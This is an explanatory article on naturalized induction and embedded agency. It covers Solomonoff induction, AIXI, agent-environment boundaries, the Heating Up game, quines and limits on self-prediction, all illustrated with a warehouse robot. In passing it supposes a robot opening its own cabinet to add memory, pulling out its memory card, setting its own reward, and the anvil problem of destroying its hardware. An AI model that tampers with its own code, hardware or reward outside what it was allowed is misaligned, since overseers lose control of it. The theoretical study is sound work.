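# Naturalized Induction: How a Reasoner Can Model a World That Contains It

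## What it takes to model a world that contains you

Induction is the step from data already seen to beliefs about what comes next. The standard mathematical theories of induction describe a reasoner that receives a stream of data from a world and predicts how the stream will continue, but they do not place the reasoner inside that world. Naturalized induction is the problem of finding a way for the reasoner to learn about the world while treating its own senses, memory and computation as physical processes in it. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the broader aim as a workable method by which a reasoner can treat itself "as fully embedded in the world it's reasoning about".

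One example of the problem is a warehouse robot that carries crates between the shelves and a loading dock. It has wheels, a camera and an arm, and it receives a point for every crate it delivers. Its learning program runs on a computer in a steel cabinet against one wall of the warehouse. The computer communicates with the robot's body by radio, and the arm can reach the cabinet door. The cabinet is an object in the warehouse like any shelf or crate, but all the robot's learning happens inside it.

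### Bayesian updating

Most formal work on the problem starts from Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner has a hypothesis class, which is the set of possible worlds or data sources to which it gives some probability, and a prior, which is the probability it gives each of them before any data arrive. After observing data $x$, it multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability which that hypothesis gave to $x$, and then rescales so that the results sum to one:

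$$P(H \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(x \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the dock door, that it is open on three mornings in four or on one morning in four, and gives each a probability of one half. The door is open on the first morning. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of an open door under that hypothesis gives 0.375 and 0.125, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The robot can now predict the next morning without choosing between the hypotheses. It averages their forecasts by these weights, 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, and expects an open door with probability 0.625. If the door is open again, the probability of the "three in four" hypothesis rises to 0.9.

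A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the robot sees. The choice of hypothesis class therefore limits what the reasoner can ever come to believe.

### Programs as hypotheses, and the simplicity prior

A general theory of learning cannot depend on an engineer writing down the two right hypotheses about a door. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a nearly all-inclusive class of hypotheses, the set of all computer programs. Each program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can execute any program. The bits a program prints are its forecast of the data, and each new observation rules out the programs that printed something else.

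In this example, 0 means a closed door, 1 means an open one, and the first four mornings read 0101. One program prints 01 repeatedly. Another prints 0101 and then only 1s. A third repeats 0011, which the data rule out on the second morning. The two remaining programs fit the record equally well but predict different outcomes for the fifth morning, so only the prior can favor one over the other.

Solomonoff's prior gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. If the alternating program takes 10 bits and its rival 13, their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the alternating program. If the robot considers only these two programs, it assigns probability 8/9 to a closed door on the fifth morning.

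Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the rule's preference for short programs from treating all strings of the same length equally. Suppose every 13-bit string has the same probability. Adding three arbitrary bits to the end of the 10-bit program produces eight 13-bit strings that all behave alike, while the 13-bit program is only one string, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter program. A weakness of the argument is that program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and for any string, however intricate, some contrived machine prints it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such machines by requiring a "natural" one, but concede that no rigorous definition of natural exists. Between two natural machines, the lengths differ by at most the size of a short translating program.

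### Solomonoff induction and its guarantee

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating on all programs with this prior. The probability it gives to a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine and the condition under the sum picks out the programs whose output begins with $x$ (leaving out padded copies). To predict the next bit $b$, the reasoner divides $M(xb)$ by $M(x)$. Some programs print $x$ and then stop, or run on for ever in silence. They add to $M(x)$ but to neither continuation, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to less than one. Mathematicians call a probability assignment with such a gap a semimeasure.

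The appeal of the scheme lies in a theorem. Suppose some program generates the data, and the shortest such program has $K$ bits. That program is always in the sum, so $M$ never gives the true sequence a probability below $2^{-K}$, however long the sequence grows. But the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, and an endless product stays above a fixed floor only if its factors approach one. Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on the total shortfall from certainty:

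$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le K \ln 2$$

For the 10-bit door program, the right-hand side is about 6.9, even over infinitely many mornings. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the number of outright wrong guesses at about 1.4 times the program's length, so a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe can cause at most about 1,400 mistakes. Vitányi and Li's *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a similar result for sources that involve chance. The expected total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities is at most $(K \ln 2)/2$, where $K$ is now the length of the shortest description of the true distribution.

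These bounds apply to totals, so they don't determine when the mistakes occur. They also assume that the source of the data is computable. $M$ itself is not computable. A computer can approach its value from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't compute how close it is.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's reasoner only watches. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added action, and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI. At each time step the agent performs an action $a$ and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, print the rule for choosing the action at step $k$, with planning up to a last step $m$:

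$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program standing for a possible environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts.
- The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. The percepts before step $k$ have already happened, so this is where the agent learns from its past.
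- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the simplicity prior again. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this inner sum as Solomonoff's $M$ with actions included.
- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the last step.
- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each "max" stands for the best choice of action once the earlier percepts are in.
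- "arg max" returns the best action itself, where "max" would return its value.

Suppose the robot has one step left to plan, and two environment programs fit its history. In a 10-bit program, the left aisle earns 1 point and the right aisle earns nothing. In a 13-bit program, the left aisle earns nothing and the right aisle earns 5 points. AIXI favors the shorter program 8 to 1, so going left earns 8/9 of a point on average and going right earns 5/9, and AIXI goes left. If the right aisle earned 10 points in the 13-bit program, going right would earn 10/9 on average, and AIXI would go right.

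Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents AIXI as a combination of two older theories. Decision theory determines what to do when the environment's probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's mixture replaces those probabilities when they are unknown. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as a reference point, defining an upper limit on machine intelligence by it. Intelligence here is measured as expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. The text adds that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

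### A reasoner among the things it models

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and explain the term by comparing AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches a screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game rewrites the player. A Cartesian agent is modelled as separate from its environment, interacting with it only through percepts and actions. Demski and Garrabrant call their player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who is an embedded agent. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on.

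They list four features of such an agent, and the warehouse robot has all of them. It lacks well-defined input and output channels. A crate pushed against the cabinet's air vent heats the processor, which can slow or corrupt the robot's thinking without any input through the camera. The robot is smaller than its environment, since the warehouse contains the cabinet and much else. It can reason about itself and improve itself, for example by opening the cabinet and adding memory. And it is made of the same sort of stuff as its surroundings, since its steel and silicon obey the same physics as the shelves.

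A hypothesis therefore has to differ from AIXI's environment programs, which take whatever action the agent chooses as input. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of a chapter of "Embedded Agency", describes such an environment as having "a slot which the agent fits into". A complete physical description of the warehouse has no such slot, because it already includes the cabinet, the currents in the processor and the arm movements they cause. The robot has to recognize one of the computations in that description as its own and connect the physical states there with what it sees and decides. Researchers call a revisable belief about that connection a bridge hypothesis.

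### Where the problem came from

The problem took its present form at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained his thinking on Facebook in 2013 and answered questions there. Rob Bensinger then worked this material into five posts on LessWrong. In the first, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Bensinger criticizes the leading models of induction for not letting reasoners "treat their own computations as processes in the world". The other four followed between January and March 2014.

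The posts called this an open problem in "Friendly AI", the group's name at the time for AI that reliably serves human interests. In a comment on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Yudkowsky explained that a system that rewrites itself relies on its model of how it works, so a sound self-model is central to keeping it stable as it changes. Another commenter, V_V, doubted that the distinction between Cartesian and naturalized reasoners was fundamental. V_V argued that a clever enough agent will learn a model of itself whenever one helps it predict, just as people start out as intuitive dualists and come to accept that drugs and injuries alter thought. If V_V is right, an agent that learns well and survives long enough can do naturalized induction without any new theory.

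In 2015 MIRI published a technical report, Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, which tried to state the problem as exactly as Solomonoff had stated his. "Embedded Agency" later listed naturalized induction under embedded world-models, alongside anthropic reasoning (how to reason when there may be several copies of oneself) and the problem that the real world may lie outside the agent's hypothesis class. Bensinger defines naturalized induction more broadly, to include anthropic reasoning.

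### Three unanswered questions

Soares says that making prediction a well-posed problem requires deciding which environments are possible, how to score a predictor in each, and how much weight to give each environment. In Solomonoff's problem, the possible environments are all Turing machines that write bits on a one-way tape. The score is logarithmic, so a predictor that gave probability 0.9 to the bit that appeared loses 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 loses 2.3. The weights come from the simplicity prior. Hutter's problem has nearly the same environments and weights but uses reward as the score. Soares finds that all three questions remain open for a reasoner inside its world.

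*Which worlds are possible?* Almost no Turing machine contains the particular algorithm under test, so it would be odd to score the algorithm on all of them. The natural remedy is to keep only the machines that do contain it, but nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what it means for one computation to contain another. The set must also include the real world. A set restricted to present-day physics could leave it out, just as a set restricted to Newtonian physics would have.

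*How should success be scored?* A robot that parks in front of a blank wall will predict its camera input almost perfectly. A robot that gives itself a second camera will have harder predictions to make but will end up knowing more, so scoring by accuracy alone could favor the robot that knows less. This comparison doesn't arise in Solomonoff's problem, because his predictor can't change its data or itself.

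The reasoner's prior should favour simple worlds, as Solomonoff's does. Measuring the simplicity of a possible world may be harder than counting the bits of a program, and it depends on what one takes possible worlds to be.

Bensinger's LessWrong entry divides the work differently, into five subproblems. One is to find where approximations of AIXI break down, with the anvil problem (the worry that such an agent would destroy its own hardware) as the leading case. Another is to choose a formal language for hypotheses, which could be programs, cellular automata, or the structures that logicians study. A third is to decide how exotic a world the reasoner should be able to consider, such as one with time travel or physics that no computer can simulate. A fourth is to find reasonable priors for bridge hypotheses. The last is to say how the reasoner should account for its own existence, including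 the chance that it has duplicates.

The two lists overlap on hypotheses and priors. Only Soares raises scoring, and only Bensinger gives bridges and copies entries of their own. Put together with the embedded agent's small size, they yield eight questions to put to any proposed solution:

1. Which worlds does it allow, in what formal language, and could the real one be among them even if current physics is wrong?
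2. What makes it true, on this proposal, that a given world contains the reasoner? The robot needs grounds for picking out the cabinet over the forklift's control unit.
3. How does it link physical states to percepts, actions and thoughts, and can evidence change the link, say after a technician swaps two camera cables?
4. What does it recommend when a world holds two identical cabinets running the same program on the same data?
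5. What prior does it put on worlds and links together, and why that one?
6. How does it measure success when the reasoner can change its sensors, its surroundings or its own code?
7. Does it give sensible forecasts for events that would damage or stop the reasoner's computation, such as the arm pulling out the cabinet's power cable?
8. Could a reasoner smaller than its world carry it out, even roughly? Soares expected the first good answers to be uncomputable and thought them worth having anyway, as Solomonoff's was, so a failure here counts against a design for a machine more than against a definition of the ideal.

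## Drawing the line between agent and environment

Anyone who builds a learning robot must first decide which parts of it count as the agent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, usually draw the line inside the robot's body. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the rule that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors therefore fall outside the agent, as a person's muscles and skeleton would. For the warehouse robot, the agent is the learning program in the cabinet, and the wheels, arm and camera are part of its environment.

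The reward also falls outside the agent, even if a circuit inside the robot computes it. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have nothing to learn. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

The convention reduces every problem of learning from reward to three signals: the agent's actions, the states it bases them on, and the rewards. An engineer can then describe the environment by a single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. Because the action comes from outside the function, the engineer can compare two actions by putting in each in turn. The same learning methods work for a robot arm and for a vat of bacteria. The actions can be motor voltages, choices of aisle,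 or even decisions about what to think about.

### What the convention assumes

A function of this kind describes the world correctly only if the agent and environment affect each other in no other way. Soares pictures a barrier between them with two slits, one letting sensory information in and the other letting motor signals out. This picture contains four assumptions, each of which can fail in the warehouse.

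- *Only percepts come in.* The motor of the dock door starts up, and the voltage surge flips a bit in the cabinet's memory. The robot now believes that a full shelf is empty, although its camera never showed an empty one.
- *Only actions go out.* A long calculation draws so much current that the warehouse lights dim, and the next camera image is darker. The robot has changed the world just by thinking.
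- *The agent's code and memory stay intact.* Percepts may add to the agent's history, but nothing else may alter it or the agent's policy, which is the rule that gives its action after each history. A technician who installs new software breaks this assumption, and so does the robot's own arm if it pulls out a memory card.
- *Turns are well defined.* The agent acts, the world responds, and then the world waits. Crates on a conveyor belt don't wait. If the belt moves at half a metre per second and the robot plans for four seconds, its target is two metres further on when the command arrives.

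Even when memory stays intact, some of it can be outside the agent. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to find a hidden goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Agents that could see the shortest path marked on the ground collected more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than agents with no visible path did with 64. Agents also needed less internal memory in an experiment where the path formed as they moved, so the benefit may not come only from the hint that a ready-made shortest path gives.

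Martin and colleagues also prove in general that a history can be shortened by at least one entry, with no loss of information about the next observation, if it contains an observation that guarantees an earlier one occurred. For example, a folded page corner shows a reader that the page was once unfolded. Tyre marks on the warehouse floor could be such an observation for the robot. The robot sees the marks through its camera, so they leave the two slits intact, but they make it harder to say that the robot's memory ends at the cabinet wall.

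### The Heating Up game

Soares turned the second assumption into a game. A box contains ten prizes and is meant to release one per agent. The agent can take a single prize (action P), or crack the box open and take all ten (action X). To crack it, the agent must reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This takes a huge amount of computation. The box also has a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent earns 1 for P and 10 for X if it stays cool, and 0 for either action if it overheats.

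Treating this as a problem for AIXI requires a function $f$ from actions to percepts. Suppose two programs take turns in the same cabinet, each with a fresh box. The first chooses P at once and gets a reward of 1. The second spends an hour trying to reverse the hash, overheats, gives up and chooses P, and gets a reward of 0. Both sent the same action, but no function has both $f(P) = 1$ and $f(P) = 0$. Making $f$ random doesn't help. If it returned 1 half the time, its average prediction of 0.5 would be wrong for both programs. The reward depends on how the program arrived at its action, which $f$ does not take as input.

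Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. A real machine could run only an approximation of AIXI. If that approximation controls which computations run on its hardware, Wyeth argues, it will learn how they affect the world, including the heat they produce. If it doesn't control them, the example is a rather unfair test, but the agent can still learn from experience of similar situations to predict when it will overheat. This is a good answer for a robot that has already lost twenty boxes after long searches, but it helps less if the robot is facing its first box and has no relevant experience.

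Wyeth proposes a harder version, in which the heat disrupts the agent's hardware and makes it take actions it did not intend. He writes that AIXI would not learn to expect this because "it does not predict its own decisions, it plans them".

### Moving the line or modelling the leak

Wyeth's first answer amounts to moving the boundary inward. The processor becomes part of the environment, and "run the long search" becomes an action like "take the left aisle". The function now has an input for the computation, so it can return 0 for searching and then choosing P, and 1 for choosing P without searching. Sutton and Barto allow such mental actions, and their rule seems to require placing the processor in the environment, since a program can't set its processor's temperature at will.

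But something must still decide whether to run the search, and whatever decides also runs in the cabinet and gives off heat. Counting that part as environment leaves a smaller decision-maker with the same problem. An engineer can stop once the remaining heat is too slight to matter, but a theory of embedded agents can't stop so easily, because at every stage the agent's model of physics still leaves out some part of the agent.

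Another option is to leave the boundary where it is and add the leak to the model of the environment. Wyeth describes a variant of AIXI, devised with Hutter, that does this for corrupted actions. An extra function may replace the agent's chosen action with another, depending on the actions and percepts so far. At every step the agent recalculates which actions it chose, so it can treat the corruption as something the environment does to its actions.

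Suppose the robot earns 5 points if it drives straight through a hot aisle and loses 20 if it swerves into a shelf, and that the heat turns half of all "straight" commands into "swerve". An agent that records what its wheels did will correctly learn that driving straight earns 5 points and swerving loses 20. It will then plan to drive straight, expect 5 points and enter the aisle again and again, although it loses 7.5 points per trip on average. An agent that records what it chose will learn that choosing "straight" loses 7.5 points on average, and it will stay out.

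This repair works only for leaks the designer thought to include. It also requires the agent's code to be intact when the agent recalculates its choices. Heat that altered the code could therefore spoil the record too, and damage that stopped the program would raise further problems.

### Three kinds of world model

Both repairs still treat the action as an input from outside the model. The alternative is to model actions and percepts together, as the output of one process. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make clear how much this changes by distinguishing three things that people might mean by a world model:

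- An environment model predicts observations, given any sequence of actions that someone might supply.
- An agent model predicts actions, given any sequence of observations.
- A joint model takes no input. It predicts the sequence of actions and observations that this agent and this environment produce together.

In all three, two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that might follow. The number of states therefore measures how much the model has to keep track of.

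The main example has a hidden coin that shows 0 or 1. The agent can "reset", which tosses the coin again, or "hold", which leaves it as it is. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the coin that is wrong with a fixed probability, here 0.1.

An environment model must handle any sequence of actions, including any number of holds in a row. Suppose the coin initially has a one-half chance of showing 1. Each hold followed by a reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 9, so the odds go from 1 to 9, 81 and 729. After one, two and three such readings, the probability is therefore 0.9, 0.988 and 0.9986. If $p$ is the current probability, the chance that another hold gives a reading of 1 is $0.1 + 0.8p$, which comes to 0.82, 0.890 and 0.8989. These forecasts approach 0.9 but never repeat, so the environment model needs infinitely many states. Although the coin has only two positions, the model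 needs a separate state for each belief about the coin that the readings can produce.

Now let a simple controller choose the actions. After a reset it always holds once. If that hold gives a reading of 1, it holds a second time. Then it resets. The agent model needs three states, one for each stage of this routine. The joint model needs five:

| Readings since the last reset | Next action | Probability that the coin shows 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
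|---|---|---|---|
| Any, once the holds are over | Reset | Irrelevant | 0.5 |
| 1 | Hold | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0 | Hold | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1, then 1 | Hold | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 0, then 1 | Hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first and last rows have the same forecast for the next reading but different next actions, so they remain separate states. Nothing else needs tracking, because this controller never holds more than twice before it tosses the coin again.

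A joint model can also represent the Heating Up game. When it covers both the box and the program that searched for an hour, it predicts a reward of 0, because it includes the heat that this particular program produces. Universal agents can also start from joint distributions, as they do in Wyeth and Hutter's work and in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

The joint model of the coin has fewer states, but it gives no forecast for a third hold in a row, since the controller never makes one. To show how much about the environment can be recovered from a joint model, Baltieri and colleagues define a restricted environment model, which gives ordinary forecasts for actions this agent might take and returns a failure symbol for any others. The joint model always determines this restricted model, which in the example has six states, the original five and one for failures. But a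 robot deciding whether to try the left aisle for the first time needs a forecast for an action it has never taken, and a joint model fitted to its past behavior may not provide one.

Joint models also keep part of the Cartesian picture. Baltieri and colleagues remove the outside source of actions in their joint model, but they still assume a fixed set of actions, a fixed set of observations and an orderly sequence of turns.

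### The boundary as a choice of description

Sutton and Barto pose an exercise about driving. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, tyre forces on the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on choices made by the observer. It starts from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to pursue it. Judging each condition requires a prior choice. A stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. A broken thermostat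 that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal, unless the observer's standard excludes trivial goals. Whether a fixed rule for responding to inputs counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behavior the observer regards as meaningful. The paper calls such a set of choices a reference frame and concludes that nobody can say whether something is an agent without one.

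The mathematics of the exchange between agent and environment doesn't determine where to draw the line either. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that an agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations, so swapping the labels "observation" and "action" turns each into the other. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the division as specific to each agent. For example, if two robots work in the same warehouse, each is part of the other's environment.

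Abel and colleagues take their firmest evidence about boundaries from Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). In the warehouse version of Jiang's example, crates labelled A and B are equally common. The only available action is to pick up a crate, which earns 1 point for A and nothing for B. A separate step shrinks each camera image before the learning program receives it, making the labels look the same. The program can therefore represent only one estimate, 0.5 points for any crate.

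If the shrinking step counts as part of the environment, there is one kind of crate, with a random reward that averages 0.5. The estimate of 0.5 is then correct, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the shrinking step counts as part of the agent, there are two kinds of crate, worth 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong about both. Its average squared error is 0.25, so the theorem guarantees only $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. The robot's actions and its average reward of 0.5 are the same in both cases. Even whether the learner's hypotheses include the truth can therefore depend on where one draws the line between agent and environment.

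Jiang then derives guarantees that don't change with the boundary, so some facts about a learner don't depend on how it is described. Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and offer no formal proof or rule for choosing a frame, though they mention one candidate rule, which is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what happens. By that rule, some boundaries are better than others. In the Heating Up game, the reward can't be predicted from the action if P and X are the only actions, but it can if the search also counts as one, even though the heat reaches the thermometer under either description.

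In Jiang's example, an observer uses the boundary to describe the robot, and the choice of boundary leaves the robot's behavior unchanged. A boundary that the robot itself uses to plan could change its behavior. Demski and Garrabrant consider two robots with the same code and the same experiences, so the choice could change what both of them do. If each robot draws the boundary around its own body, it will plan as if its decision moves one robot, but if it identifies with the computation they share, it will plan as if its decision moves both.

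## Checking that a model of the whole can fit inside a part

A joint model of the warehouse covers the cabinet as well as the shelves. If the robot stores that model in the cabinet, the model has to cover itself. In 1899 the American philosopher Josiah Royce described a similar case, a perfect map of England drawn on the ground somewhere in England. The map is part of England, so it must show a smaller map of itself, and that smaller map must show a still smaller one, without end.

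At a scale of 1 to 1,000, the first map would be about 600 metres long, the second 60 centimetres and the third 0.6 millimetres. The sixth would be far smaller than an atom. Royce accepted the endless series and used it as an example of a real infinity. But a computer memory has a smallest part, so no perfect picture of this kind fits in the cabinet. MIRI describes the worry as "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

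The regress arises because a map shows a thing by containing a small likeness of it, so a map that shows itself needs space for a likeness of itself. A description in code can instead leave out part of itself and include an instruction that produces that part.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. The obvious approach of quoting the whole source code inside the program fails in the same way as Royce's map, because the quoted text would have to include its own quotation marks and everything between them.

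The solution is to store a text with a gap in it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give an example in the programming language Python. A slightly shorter version is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

1. The first instruction stores the 21 characters between the quotation marks under the name `c`. They spell out the program, except that `%r` marks a gap where the quoted text should be and one percent sign is doubled.
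2. The second instruction fills the gap in `c` with `c` itself. Python inserts the stored text at `%r`, adds quotation marks around it and reduces the double percent sign to a single one.
3. The result has 41 characters and matches the whole program, and Python prints it.

The 21 characters are only part of the program, but together with the rule for filling the gap they determine all of it. They don't have to contain a smaller copy, because the program uses the same text twice, once as the pattern and once as the filling.

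The mathematician John von Neumann used the same method in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine has a constructor that can build any machine from a blueprint, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, a controller, and a blueprint of these three parts. The constructor builds a new constructor, copier and controller from the blueprint, the copier duplicates the blueprint, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new parts. The blueprint therefore doesn't need to contain a drawing of itself.

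### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own code than print it. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes, and let $f$ be any computable rule that turns every program into some program. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that there is always a program $e$ with

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$, which the rule can build from the full text of $e$. If $f$ turns each program $x$ into one that prints $x$, then $e$ is a quine. If $f$ turns $x$ into a program that simulates $x$ for at most $T$ steps, then $e$ simulates itself for at most $T$ steps. In effect, a programmer can begin any program with "let $x$ be my own source code".

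The proof again uses a text twice. For any program $u$, let $d(u)$ be the program "run $u$ on its own text, then run the program it outputs". Let $v$ be a program that computes $f(d(u))$ from $u$, and let $e$ be $d(v)$. Running $e$ means running $v$ on its own text, which produces $f(d(v))$, and then running that. But $d(v)$ is $e$, so $e$ does what $f(e)$ does. The theorem assumes a language that can run programs supplied as data, and it sets no limit on memory or time.

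Zhang and colleagues also argue the converse, that a system able to rewrite all of itself must contain a description of itself. They require that the system can compute and make any edit to any region of its code, leave the rest unchanged, and keep this ability afterwards. Their proof uses the empty edit, which changes nothing. The new code must match the old symbol for symbol, so the system can produce its own complete code. No finite text contains a full copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must store something shorter and expand it, as a quine does.

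The theorem assumes that the system is finite, receives none of its code from outside, and computes its edits itself. Ordinary software often breaks the second assumption, since a program can usually read its own file from disk. The proof also treats an edit as writing out a complete new program. A robot that changes line 40 of a file in place doesn't have to produce the other lines, so it could edit any line without being able to reproduce the whole program. The result therefore fits a program with no access to its own storage better than it fits the warehouse robot. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed language models can read and control their own weights.

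Even a full description isn't enough for a system to determine which edits are good. Zhang and colleagues derive this from Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide for every program whether its behavior meets a given standard, if some programs meet that standard and others don't.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Arguments about whether a reasoner can model itself often run together four different things it might have.

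| What the robot would have | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| A complete description of its own program | Yes, if it has room to store and expand the description |
| A record of the exact physical state of itself and its world now | In special cases, but not for every state they could be in |
| The full future state of itself and its world, worked out before it happens | No, though it can forecast selected features early |
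| A true forecast of its own choice, which it reads before choosing | Only if the forecast stays true once the robot has read it |

Quines and Kleene's theorem settle only the question about descriptions. A quine prints its own code, but not the contents of the computer's memory or the voltages in the computer's wires.

### Recording the present state

Suppose the cabinet has three switches and the rest of the warehouse has two. The whole warehouse then has 32 possible states and the cabinet has eight, so each state of the cabinet occurs in four different states of the whole. The robot's records are identical in all four, so it can't tell them apart.

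In 1995 the physicist Thomas Breuer proved a general theorem of this kind that also covers quantum systems. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) presents it, an observer inside a system can't distinguish two states of the whole system if the observer's own part is the same in both, and every non-trivial case has at least one such pair. The theorem applies only if the rest of the world can vary while the observer stays the same. If physical law allowed only eight of the 32 states, one for each state of the cabinet, the robot's memory could in principle identify them all.

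The robot may also fail to observe its own part. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, assumes that the outcome of an observation becomes a property of the observer's state when the observation ends. Under this assumption, he shows by a diagonal argument that no observer can observe its own state perfectly. Suppose the robot checks whether a certain bit of its memory will be 0 when the check ends, and stores the answer in that same bit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Either answer is wrong, because storing "yes" sets the bit to 1 and storing "no" sets it to 0. The robot could still correctly record what the bit was a moment earlier.

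### Computing the future before it happens

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical mechanics, no calculating machine could fully predict its own future. Such a machine would need up-to-date information about itself, but taking in that information changes the machine, and a complete answer would come too late. In *The Open Universe*, a review in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith called Popper's conclusion about calculators reasonable.

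Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a computer can calculate the full state of a universe that contains it, as long as the answer may arrive late. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The universe is deterministic and moves in discrete steps, and a computable function $g$ gives its state at any later time.
- It contains a computer that can run any program. The program is there from the start, and the data come in from the environment.
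- The environment has finitely many states, but the computer can always add more memory.

Let $w_0$ be the starting state of the environment, $n$ the program in the computer, and $\Delta t$ the moment to simulate. Kleene's theorem then supplies a program $n^*$ whose output is

$$T_{n^*}(w_0) = g(\Delta t,\, w_0,\, n^*)$$

The right-hand side is the state of the whole universe at $\Delta t$, including the computer running $n^*$. The same program works for every starting state of the environment.

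One of Wolpert's examples shows why this does not require an endless series of simulations. At noon the computer copies the state of its environment, and nothing disturbs the computer afterwards. It does nothing but count until 12:01, so it can easily compute its own state at that time. It then uses the copy to compute the state of its environment at 12:01. When it finishes, perhaps an hour later, its memory holds the state of the whole universe at 12:01. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, but it meets the formal definition of self-simulation.

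The delay is unavoidable. If the computer finished by 12:01, its memory at 12:01 would contain both the state of the environment and its own full contents, so it would have to be longer than itself. This proof assumes that the environment has at least two possible states and that the computer writes out the whole answer. The robot can still forecast at noon that its battery will be flat by six.

The assumption about memory matters more for the robot. Wolpert's computer can grow without limit while its environment stays finite, so the part can become larger than everything around it. A cabinet with a fixed amount of memory doesn't meet this condition. The theorem shows that self-simulation isn't inherently contradictory, but it doesn't give the robot a way to simulate itself.

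### Reading a forecast of one's own choice

Suppose the robot comes to a junction where a screen forecasts which way it will turn. The robot reads the forecast and turns the other way, so either forecast will be false. A forecast in a sealed envelope could be true, because the robot's choice wouldn't depend on it. In a similar example from MIRI, a mapmaker must draw the route of an unfinished road, but the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else.

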